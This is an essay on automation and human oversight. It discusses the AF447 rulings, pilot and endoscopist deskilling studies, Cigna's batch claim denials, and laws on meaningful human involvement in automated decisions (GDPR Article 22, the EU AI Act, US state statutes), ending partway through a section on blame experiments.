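*Les fautes retenues* (2026) lists six faults that the judges identified. Air France had not given its pilots suitable training for the situation or learned from its crews' reports of iced probes in 2008 and 2009. Airbus had underestimated the danger of the failure, been slow to inform airlines, and designed a display that did not show crews what had gone wrong. It had also failed to introduce a dedicated stall-recovery procedure, which the court thought would have allowed the crew to respond correctly. Experts said the aircraft was still recoverable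 at 35,000 feet.

On each count, the court held that the fault had contributed "indirectly but certainly" to the situation that led to the deaths, a causal link the trial court had not found. It rejected Airbus's argument that the pilots' errors alone had caused the crash.

The court called the companies "solely and entirely responsible", according to an AFP story that Dawn published as *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026). That would be hard to defend as a description of causes, because the aircraft would not have stalled when it did without the flying pilot's inputs. It is easier to defend as a judgement about blame, because a pilot can cause a crash without being at fault if he makes an error that his employer never properly trained him to avoid.

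The pilots' union SNPL, a civil party in the case, welcomed the decision in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026) and repeated that making the pilots alone bear responsibility was unacceptable. The president of the victims' association said the pilots had been "rehabilitated", according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026).

Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases. Airbus said in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the conviction contradicted the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' position at the first trial. Lawyers expect the appeals to take years, and a third trial is possible.

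In Tempe, prosecutors charged the operator and found no basis for charging the company. The French courts tried only companies, but the Air France pilots had died, so no court had to decide whether to punish them as well. The different outcomes are therefore limited evidence of a difference between the two legal systems.

### What happens to pilots' skills

We can't tell from an accident how common a weakness is. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots for it. The pilots flew routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, with varying amounts of automation available. The researchers graded their flying and asked them at intervals what they were thinking about.

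The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed. The crew of Flight 447 noticed that they had lost their speed readings but never connected the loss with the procedure for dealing with it.

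Pilots whose thoughts wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks. Casner and colleagues suggested that people may keep their cognitive skills if they stay engaged in supervising the machine. The study cannot establish this, because pilots with weaker skills might also find it harder to stay engaged. It also compared the pilots' performance on different tasks, not before and after years of automated flying.

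Later work was less reassuring about hand-flying. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an instrument approach by hand in a simulator. They compared captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the correct path, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did. This fits Bainbridge's claim that a skilled operator can become a beginner again, although long-haul and short-haul pilots may have differed in more than practice.

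The two results are compatible because Casner and colleagues judged whether pilots could still fly acceptably, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured fine differences in precision. A pilot may lose some precision and still land safely. Failing to recognise a broken instrument is more dangerous, because even a precise pilot will then fly the aircraft incorrectly.

The way airlines test pilots can hide such problems, because a pilot can pass every scheduled check and still be unready for the same emergency when it comes unexpectedly. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 airline pilots on emergencies the pilots regularly practised. Nearly all responded correctly when an emergency came in its familiar form, but when it came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely from pilot to pilot.

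### Colonoscopy in four Polish centres

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the patient's bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen in real time, and the doctor decides whether each one is an adenoma. Unlike an autopilot, the software leaves the steering to the doctor, so if it weakens any skill, it should be the doctor's ability to spot adenomas.

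Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for such a loss of skill in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres had introduced detection software at the end of 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, examinations were randomly assigned, by date, to be done with or without the software. This produced a set of examinations that doctors did without AI while using it on other days.

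The researchers compared unassisted examinations in the three months before the software arrived with those in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the change and did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the drop ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and a drop remained when the researchers adjusted for factors such as the patients' age and sex.

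In *Adenoma Detection Rate and Risk of Colorectal Cancer and Death* (2014), Corley, Jensen and colleagues found that patients' risk of developing colorectal cancer after the examination was 3% lower for each extra percentage point in their doctor's detection rate. If the same relationship held for a single doctor whose rate fell by six points, the risk would rise by about 20% (1/0.97⁶ ≈ 1.20). That is a large assumption, because Corley and colleagues compared different doctors and did not follow individuals whose rates changed.

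### Other explanations for the drop

The Polish study was observational. After the software arrived, patients were assigned by chance to have AI or not, but they were not randomised between the earlier and later periods. Patients in the later months may have had fewer adenomas for reasons other than age and sex.

The centres also carried out 74% more colonoscopies in the second period than in the first (1,382 compared with 795), counting those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that the heavier workload could have lowered detection by leaving doctors more tired or rushed.

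The examinations with AI give this objection some support. Doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% without it a few months earlier. If only their skill had changed, the software failed to make up for a loss that developed in three months at most. It seems at least as likely that something else lowered detection in all the examinations. But the difference between 25.3% and 28.4% is small enough to be due to chance, so this evidence is not conclusive.

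The study had no comparison group of centres that did not adopt AI. With such a group, the effect of AI would be the change at the AI centres minus the change at the other centres over the same months, provided that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. If detection at the other centres had fallen by four points, for example, AI would account for only two points of the six-point fall in Poland.

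Even if AI caused the whole drop, the doctors may not have lost a skill. Three months is a short time to lose an ability built over thousands of examinations. They may instead have developed a habit of waiting for the software to mark the screen, and searched less actively on days when it was off. That habit could disappear after a few weeks without AI, while a lost skill would need retraining. The patient's adenoma goes undetected in either case, but a hospital would need to know the cause to fix the problem.

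The study is therefore a reason to monitor how doctors perform without AI, not proof that AI makes them worse. Most hospitals that adopt such software would not detect a decline of this size, because they would have no random set of examinations done without it.

### How a decider becomes a relay

Someone who makes a decision, rather than relaying a machine's, can recognise a wrong answer and replace it with a better one. A doctor who can no longer tell a good suggestion from a bad one keeps the job and the right to overrule the machine, but has no good basis for using that right.

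The formula for when review adds errors shows why such a doctor might stop trying. Suppose again that a machine makes 10,000 decisions and gets 200 wrong. A skilled reviewer who catches half the errors and wrongly overturns 0.5% of the correct decisions removes 100 errors and adds 49, leaving 149. After years without practice, the same reviewer catches 20% of the errors and wrongly overturns 1% of the correct decisions. That removes 40 errors and adds 98, leaving 258, which is more than the 200 that would remain if the reviewer accepted every decision.

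These rates are invented, but they show that a conscientious person who knows how far their skill has declined could reasonably decide to follow the machine every time. This differs from automation bias, because the person has judged correctly that the machine is more reliable. It also makes the decline harder to reverse, since the person misses a chance to practise each time they accept an answer.

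An experiment with radiologists suggests that skill partly protects people from a machine's errors. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, readers at every level of experience were correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, very experienced readers were correct 46% of the time and inexperienced readers only 20%.

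The experiment compared people with different amounts of experience, so it does not show what happens when one person's skill declines. But it does show that formal authority counts for little without skill, because every reader was free to reject the machine's suggestion and the inexperienced ones usually accepted it. If very experienced readers' skills fell to the level of the inexperienced ones, they would correct fewer than half as many of the machine's errors, though the hospital's records would still list them as senior radiologists.

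Bainbridge wrote that an operator who ends up only carrying out a computer's instructions is acting as a "transducer", a part that converts one kind of signal into another, and that the computer could use a more reliable one. She thought the job title might survive anyway, because workers whose jobs have shrunk to monitoring may insist on high pay as the last sign of a status that the work no longer supports.

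Managers may not notice the change either, because skilled and unskilled supervisors' results look much the same while the machine works. The difference appears when the machine fails, when it is too late to train anyone.

### Who owes the practice

If a machine is reliable, has a backup and can stop safely, a deployer may reasonably let people forget how to do its job. An aircraft in cruise can't stop, so it needs pilots who can fly it. The obligation to keep people in practice arises when a deployer or regulator counts on them as the safeguard. An airline that tells passengers a trained crew will handle failures has to make sure its crews can do so.

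The duty to maintain these skills arguably falls on the workers, since pilots and doctors are professionals who answer for their own competence and have some freedom to practise. A pilot can fly an approach by hand in good weather, and a doctor can search the screen properly before looking at the software's marks. Someone who refuses such opportunities for years, or hides a known weakness, bears part of the blame for what follows.

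But workers often can't arrange the most important practice themselves. Pilots cannot rehearse a high-altitude stall with passengers on board, and the airline controls access to the simulator. Practice also requires feedback, as Bainbridge stressed, and a doctor who misses an adenoma usually never finds out. The hospital has the records that would show a falling detection rate. It also decides how many patients she sees in a day and whether she ever works without AI.

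The employer also keeps most of the savings from automation, so it has another reason to pay for the practice. The Cour d'appel de Paris put this part of the duty on the employer when it found Air France at fault for unsuitable training. It also put part of the duty on the manufacturer, because an airline cannot prepare its pilots for a danger that the manufacturer has underestimated or been slow to report.

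Regulators have since made some of this practice compulsory. The BEA recommended regular exercises in manual handling and stall recovery, including at high altitude, and training that includes surprise events. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's 2013 rule, *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers*, requires airlines to train pilots to recover from full stalls and to fly by hand without reliable airspeed. Airlines had until March 2019 to comply.

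Pilots can practise in a simulator without endangering anyone, but doctors who practise on real patients can harm them. Suppose a clinic finds adenomas in 30% of patients with AI and 25% without it, and sets aside 100 examinations a year for unassisted practice. On average, five patients would leave with adenomas that the software would have helped to find. The clinic could reduce this harm by having doctors practise on recorded examinations, or by having a colleague watch the software's output and point out anything the doctor missed before the examination ends. Either would take paid hours, which is another reason individual doctors cannot be expected to arrange it alone.

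A person can meet the formal requirements without having had the right practice. The monitoring co-pilot on Flight 447 had not landed an A330 since 9 March, so he flew the outward leg to Rio himself to keep his qualification current. He met the requirements, but they did not include having flown by hand at 35,000 feet.

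## Office staff who sign off a computer's decisions, and what courts accept as human involvement

Many laws treat a decision differently depending on whether a person made it. Some require a qualified person to decide, and others protect people only against decisions that a machine makes alone. An organisation can try to satisfy either kind by having an employee sign what the software produces. Courts and legislators have therefore had to settle how much the employee must do for the decision to count as human.

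One well-documented American dispute concerns doctors who review claims for a health insurer. Unlike some pilots and hospital doctors, whose skills may have faded, these doctors still had the skill, training and authority to reject the software's output. But former colleagues said they had about a second per case and almost no information about the patient.

### Denials in batches

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described how the insurer Cigna refused to pay for certain tests and treatments. Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), checks claims against a list of the procedures the insurer accepts for particular illnesses. It sends those that don't match to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna to review claims. Former employees said the doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and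 one said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at that average. Every month Cigna sent its medical directors a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared such cases.

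The savings depended on keeping the review short. Denying a claim the conventional way, with review by a nurse and then a doctor, could cost an insurer a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay the claim. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that it would turn down 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim, which is probably less than a full review of each would have cost.

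Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only 5% of them to do so. Suppose 2% of 300,000 denials were wrong. If 5% of the patients affected appealed, only 300 of the 6,000 mistakes would be reviewed. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, was one of the few who persisted after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed he lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test.

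### Cigna's reply

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and told ProPublica it was incorrect to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody lost care because the review took place after treatment. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes the company as saying that PxDx "is not powered by AI or an algorithm".

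Cigna gave a fuller account in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing it prepared with patients who are suing it. It said that medical directors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information, and approved the denial only if they agreed with it. It called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not give another.

Part of this defence is reasonable. If a policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses, checking a code against a list takes a moment and requires no medical file, and a computer will do it more consistently than a doctor. But then the doctor's signature adds nothing to the check, and nobody is left to notice a patient whose circumstances the list does not cover, which is the main reason for asking a doctor.

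### What the judge decided

The patients sued Cigna in July 2023, in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*. They say that their insurance plans promised a decision "by a Medical Director" and that Cigna let software decide instead. Cigna replied that its doctors used the software, so a medical director did make each decision.

Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). American courts often defer to an insurer's reading of its own plan. Drozd assumed Cigna was entitled to that deference and still found its reading unreasonable, because it would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He reached the same conclusion about a California statute that allows only a licensed professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. He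 wrote that, on the patients' account, a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

At this stage, a judge must assume that the patients' allegations are true. Drozd therefore ruled that merely pressing a button would not satisfy the plan or the statute, without deciding whether Cigna's doctors had done only that. He also dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment.

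The order also shows how hard it can be for people to challenge a machine's part in a decision. A Cigna medical officer swore that every PxDx denial produces its own letter and that three of the six patients had received none. Those three had no evidence against this, so they could not contest the use of PxDx. Another patient had received a letter mentioning PxDx in 2016, but said he learned what the system did only from the 2023 article. The judge dismissed his state-law claim as too late.

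Two named patients remain in the case after a third withdrew in August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) later that month, both sides proposed that the patients ask the court by 29 October to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected. The trial date is 30 November 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut. Both cases name only Cigna businesses as defendants, not its doctors.

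### State laws that require a clinician

The statute that Drozd applied was already law when the patients sued. *California SB 1120* (2024) has since added rules on software. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) reports that four states passed laws against denial by AI in 2025, and Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* lists seven more laws from the following year. The table draws on the text of SB 1120, the Arizona bill as the legislature passed it, and the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026).

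| State | In force from | What the law requires before an insurer denies care as medically unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2025 | A competent licensed professional decides after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances |
| Washington | 11 June 2026 | A licensed professional decides after reviewing the same three things |
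| Arizona | 1 July 2026 | The medical director reviews each denial individually, uses independent medical judgment and does not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation |
| Iowa | 1 July 2026 | AI may do the first review but may not be the sole basis for a denial; a qualified reviewer or clinical peer decides |
| Georgia | 1 January 2027 | A clinical peer takes part in a review before AI can issue a denial, and AI may not supersede that person's judgment |
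| Utah | 1 January 2027 | The person who denies the request uses independent medical judgment and does not rely solely on any other source |

An insurer could argue that a doctor's signature on an unread file satisfies a "sole basis" rule because the doctor's approval is a second basis for the denial. Drozd's reasoning suggests that this would fail, but a patient would have to prove what the doctor was thinking. The California and Washington rules are easier to enforce because they name what a reviewer must consider, and computer logs usually record whether anyone opened the file. Texas restricts the machine more tightly, barring an automated system from making a denial even "partly", according to the American Medical Association.

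Cigna's claim that PxDx is not AI would probably not help the company under the new California rules, which cover any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool". Arizona's rule does not mention technology, so it applies equally whether a doctor copies a computer, a nurse or a spreadsheet. None of the rules in the table sets a minimum time for a review or a maximum number of reviews per doctor.

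Many patients fall outside these laws. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), by the health research organisation KFF, explains that a federal statute, ERISA, exempts employers who pay their workers' claims themselves from most state insurance law. Most Americans insured through work are in such plans. Most of the state laws also cover only judgements of medical necessity, so they may not apply when an insurer rejects a claim because the plan excludes the treatment. The Trump administration has proposed that Congress override many state AI laws, which could remove these protections.

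Federal law offers some protection in the meantime. Private Medicare insurers must have a health professional review denials based on medical necessity. KFF also reports that the US Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of denying claims in bulk without individual review. The company settled, and a fund now compensates patients whose claims were improperly denied.

### Article 22 and the token human

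Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

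Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to add a person. If an employee takes part in the decision, the article no longer applies, and the person affected loses the right it gives them to demand human intervention. Someone refused a loan by a token reviewer could therefore be worse off than someone refused by a machine alone, because nobody has considered either case, but only the second applicant can use Article 22 to insist that somebody does.

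European data protection regulators tried to close this gap in guidelines revised in 2018. They wrote that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The oversight must be meaningful, and the person carrying it out must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. These requirements resemble the conditions for any effective check, although the guidelines do not mention time. The guidelines do not bind courts, so what counts as involvement remained an open question until people began to sue.

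### Uber's reviewers

Some of the first important cases came from drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for alleged fraud. Uber's software had flagged irregular trips in one case and the use of software to manipulate the app in another, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). The drivers received no further explanation and had no right of appeal. In April 2021 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to reinstate one group of drivers in a default judgment, without hearing Uber's side.

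Uber did contest a separate case, arguing that Article 22 did not apply because employees in a risk team in Kraków had reviewed the software's findings before anyone lost access to the app. The first court accepted this, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding on 4 April 2023. It held that the reviews had not been "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation by Fountain Court Chambers (2023), whose member Jacob Turner had assisted the drivers' side at first instance. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, summarises the ruling the same way.

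The court found that Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, or how far their own analysis had shaped the outcome. Nobody had spoken to the drivers before dismissing them. A manager who suspects an employee of fraud would normally ask the employee about it, and a reviewer who sees only the data that triggered the alert has little chance of learning of an innocent explanation.

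The burden of proof made a large difference. The drivers could not have known what happened in an office in Kraków, just as Cigna's patients could not show which of their claims had gone through PxDx. The Amsterdam court placed the burden on Uber, which held the records, by expecting it to show that its staff had really decided. In California, the three patients without a letter lost their challenge to PxDx because they lacked evidence.

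The ruling led to disclosure more than to compensation for lost work. The court ordered Uber to explain how it had used automation in decisions about the drivers and, according to Eurofound, refused to let the company withhold relevant information as a trade secret. Uber did not fully comply, and in October 2023 a lower court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties to two drivers, from Britain and Portugal, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber fined €584,000 for lack of transparency in automated firing*.

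### When a score is the decision

In the SCHUFA case, which the EU's Court of Justice decided on 7 December 2023, the software and the staff who used its output belonged to different companies, unlike at Uber. SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but would not disclose how much weight it gave to different facts. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

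The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders refused almost every consumer loan application from someone with a poor score. If the court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, SCHUFA would have owed the applicant no explanation because it had not decided anything, and the lender could not have given her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

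The Amsterdam court asked what the reviewers had done, whereas the Court of Justice asked how much the outcome depended on the score. Under the Court of Justice's approach, nobody has to prove that a bank employee was careless. A loan officer may read every file attentively and still refuse nearly everyone with a low score, because the bank's policy requires it or because the score is usually right. The score then counts as the decision, and the agency that produced the score has to answer for it. This helps applicants whose bankers cannot explain a refusal, as some bankers told Lee and colleagues they could not.

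The test is imprecise because the court did not define how strong the reliance must be. A lender that refuses 99% of low scorers plainly draws strongly on the score, but one that refuses 70% after looking at income and rent is harder to classify. Some lenders may respond by giving their staff real discretion, which Article 22 is meant to encourage, while others may only produce paperwork that makes the score look less decisive than it was.

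### Britain's wording

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which is the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. The Act makes law what the European regulators had only recommended, and its reference to profiling could allow reasoning like that in SCHUFA.

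The Act does not define "meaningful". Ministers can specify by regulation under the Act which kinds of case do or do not involve a person meaningfully, so they could tighten or loosen the test without a new Act.

Britain has also changed the rules for decisions that fail the test. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by machine alone, provided that they inform the person, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Companies probably have less reason to hire a token reviewer now that they can automate openly and still comply. However, more people will receive decisions that no human considers unless they ask.

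### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

The GDPR asks after the event whether a person took part in a decision. The EU's AI Act requires companies to prepare for that person beforehand. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, select job applicants or help decide whether to dismiss workers. The provider, the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

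- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Under the EU AI Act, the provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, and identify further measures for the deployer to carry out. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act is most specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule has exceptions for some police and border work.

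Article 14 might not apply to a system like PxDx. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing in health insurance but does not mention a private insurer's handling of claims. The Act is also not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, which is how Cigna describes its matching of procedures to diagnoses. Article 22 of the GDPR can apply whether or not a system is AI, so it would protect a European patient better.

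Article 14 is also not yet binding. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the EU postponed it through an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The duties for systems on the high-risk list now begin on 2 December 2027, a date the Slovenian regulator AKOS also gives. Systems built into regulated products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains. The EU delayed the duties partly so that companies could see the technical standards before they had to comply.

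### Why awareness may not be enough

The clause on automation bias is unusual because it turns a finding from psychology into a legal duty. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that it is weak. It requires only that overseers can remain aware of the bias, not that anyone reduce it. It also mainly addresses the provider, although the causes of over-reliance often lie in the deployer's workplace.

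A provider could satisfy the clause with a warning on the screen and a page in the manual. If the deployer then allows reviewers only seconds per file, they cannot check properly, however well they understand automation bias. The provider cannot hire more reviewers, and the deployer can point out that it bought a system with the required warning. Article 26 partly addresses this objection, since a court could read "necessary support" to include enough time, although the Act does not state this.

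Enforcement is also difficult because following a machine's wrong recommendation does not prove bias. A careful person with the same evidence might have agreed with it. A regulator would need to know how often people should have disagreed, which requires cases with known answers or a comparison with people who decided without the machine. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on automation bias and on how people work with AI. They also ask whether the law should regulate the risk of biased decisions directly instead of only requiring awareness of it. Direct regulation would put more pressure on deployers to change workloads, but regulators would need far better evidence than most organisations now collect.

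### Who pays under European law

A decision can break oversight rules without anyone receiving compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes compensation easier for some victims to obtain. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but they do not have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the victim has shown that it is likely.

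The directive also prevents a manufacturer from reducing its liability to a victim by blaming the human in the loop. If defective software recommends a dangerous dose and a hospital doctor approves it without checking, the patient can recover the whole loss from the manufacturer, even though the doctor's mistake contributed to the injury. The manufacturer may then seek a share from the hospital or the doctor under national law.

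But the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, which are usually the kinds of harm caused by decisions that office staff sign. A refused loan, a dismissal from Uber or an unpaid bill for a blood test would therefore not qualify, however defective the software was.

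Victims of those decisions have to rely on other laws. Under the GDPR, people can claim compensation for damage caused by an unlawful automated decision from the organisation that controlled the data, but not from its clerk. National laws on contract, employment and negligence may also help. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have made negligence involving AI easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

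### How Colorado divides the fault

Colorado has addressed discrimination, which the European directive leaves out. Governor Jared Polis signed a law on 14 May 2026 to replace the state's earlier AI Act. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, including those on insurance and public benefits.

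In Colorado, a token human is less useful to a deployer, because even a person who gives each case real thought does not take a decision outside the law if the tool materially influenced it. California's privacy regulations cover a tool only if it "substantially replace[s]" human decision-making (DLA Piper, 2026), so a company can stay outside them by keeping a person who decides. The Colorado test resembles the one in SCHUFA, since both depend more on the machine's influence than on the human's presence.

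If a decision breaks Colorado's existing laws against discrimination, a court divides the fault between the developer and the deployer by how much each contributed. According to Mondaq, the developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool as intended, and neither can shift liability for its own discriminatory conduct to the other by contract. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* reports that the earlier act provided for joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the full damages from either party.

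The change matters most when one party cannot pay. Suppose a bankrupt lender was 70% at fault for a loss of $100,000 and the developer 30%. Under joint and several liability, the applicant could recover the full sum from the developer. If each party pays only its own share, the applicant gets $30,000. The new law does not change other rules on joint liability, so the result may depend on them. Whoever divides the fault must also compare people with software, and experiments have begun to test how jurors do this.

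Colorado's new AI law gives people no new right to sue. Only the state's attorney general can enforce its rules on disclosure, records and consumer rights, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, but people can still bring claims under older discrimination law. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* notes that a company has 60 days to correct a violation after receiving notice, unless it is a repeat offender. The new law also drops the earlier act's requirements for impact assessments and risk-management programmes, which might have revealed that a reviewer had no time to check decisions.

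### Where the signer can still be liable

These laws mostly target organisations, as Britain's Automated Vehicles Act does for driverless cars, but they do not abolish the ordinary liability of the person who signs. In common-law countries an employer must usually pay for an employee's negligence at work, and the employee remains liable as well. Claimants tend to sue the employer because it has more money. A clerk is unlikely to face such a claim over a loan because she rarely owes the applicant a personal duty of care, but a treating doctor does owe one to the patient. A doctor who approves a harmful recommendation that a competent colleague would have rejected cannot use the software's involvement as a complete defence.

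A professional also risks losing a licence. In 1997 an Arizona appeal court held, in *Murphy v. Board of Medical Examiners*, that the state medical board had authority over an insurer's medical director who had refused to approve a gallbladder operation, because the refusal was a medical decision. This is awkward for a doctor who signs denials without reading them, because the law requires a medical decision and the insurer needs the doctor to have made one. A board can ask a doctor who did make one why it took only a second, while a doctor who didn't has put a professional signature to a judgement that was never made.

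Some of the new state laws may increase that exposure. Arizona and Utah require the individual reviewer to use independent judgment. Washington requires insurers to disclose the reviewer's credentials and specialty. California requires denial letters to treating providers to include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. That rule makes the reviewer answerable without making them pay damages. The treating doctor can call to dispute the denial, but this works only if the reviewer knows something about the case.

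These consequences are hard to justify for a reviewer whose employer allowed no time to read the files. The medical director who signed van Terheyden's letter denied about 60,000 claims in one month. Spending one minute on each would have taken 1,000 hours, about a month's work for six full-time doctors, and only the insurer could have hired them.

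## Experiments on whom people blame

In many American lawsuits, jurors decide how much of the fault for a harm belongs to each party. If Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone is right, they will assign too much fault to the person who worked with the machine. Psychologists have tested this by writing short stories in which a person and a machine both contribute to a harm, changing one detail at a time, and asking readers who is to blame.

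### When both drivers fail

The best-known experiments appear in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, by Awad, Levine and six co-authors (2020). Participants read about a car with two drivers, one who drives and one who monitors and can take over. Either driver could be a human or software, and in every story the car kills a pedestrian. In a "bad intervention", the main driver is on a safe course and the second driver swerves into the pedestrian. In a "missed intervention", the main driver heads for the pedestrian and the second driver does nothing. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame on a 100-point scale, and in most of the studies also how much each had caused the death. When a driver was software, they rated either the car or the company that designed it.

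After a bad intervention, participants blamed whichever driver had swerved. In the first study, they rated that driver about 64 points more harshly than the other, with no reliable difference between human and software drivers. But when both drivers had failed, participants in all five studies rated the human more harshly.

| Study | Participants | What they read | Extra points for the human when both failed |
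|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short descriptions | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short descriptions | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | A dilemma between killing one pedestrian and killing five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper articles | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US population | Realistic newspaper articles | 2.6 |

The gap arose mainly because participants blamed the software less when a human was also in the car. In the second study, they gave a fully automated car 75.6 points for failing to avoid the pedestrian. They gave the software 59.5 when a human had the job of monitoring it, and 48.5 when it was only backing up a human driver.

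The direction of the result was consistent, but its size varied. In the fifth study, the largest and most representative, the human scored only 2.6 points more, so on average these participants blamed the human and the machine almost equally. Awad and Levine concluded that juries would be biased towards absolving manufacturers when both drivers fail, and that federal safety rules might be needed to correct this. Their first two studies support that concern much better than the fifth.

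### When there is only one driver

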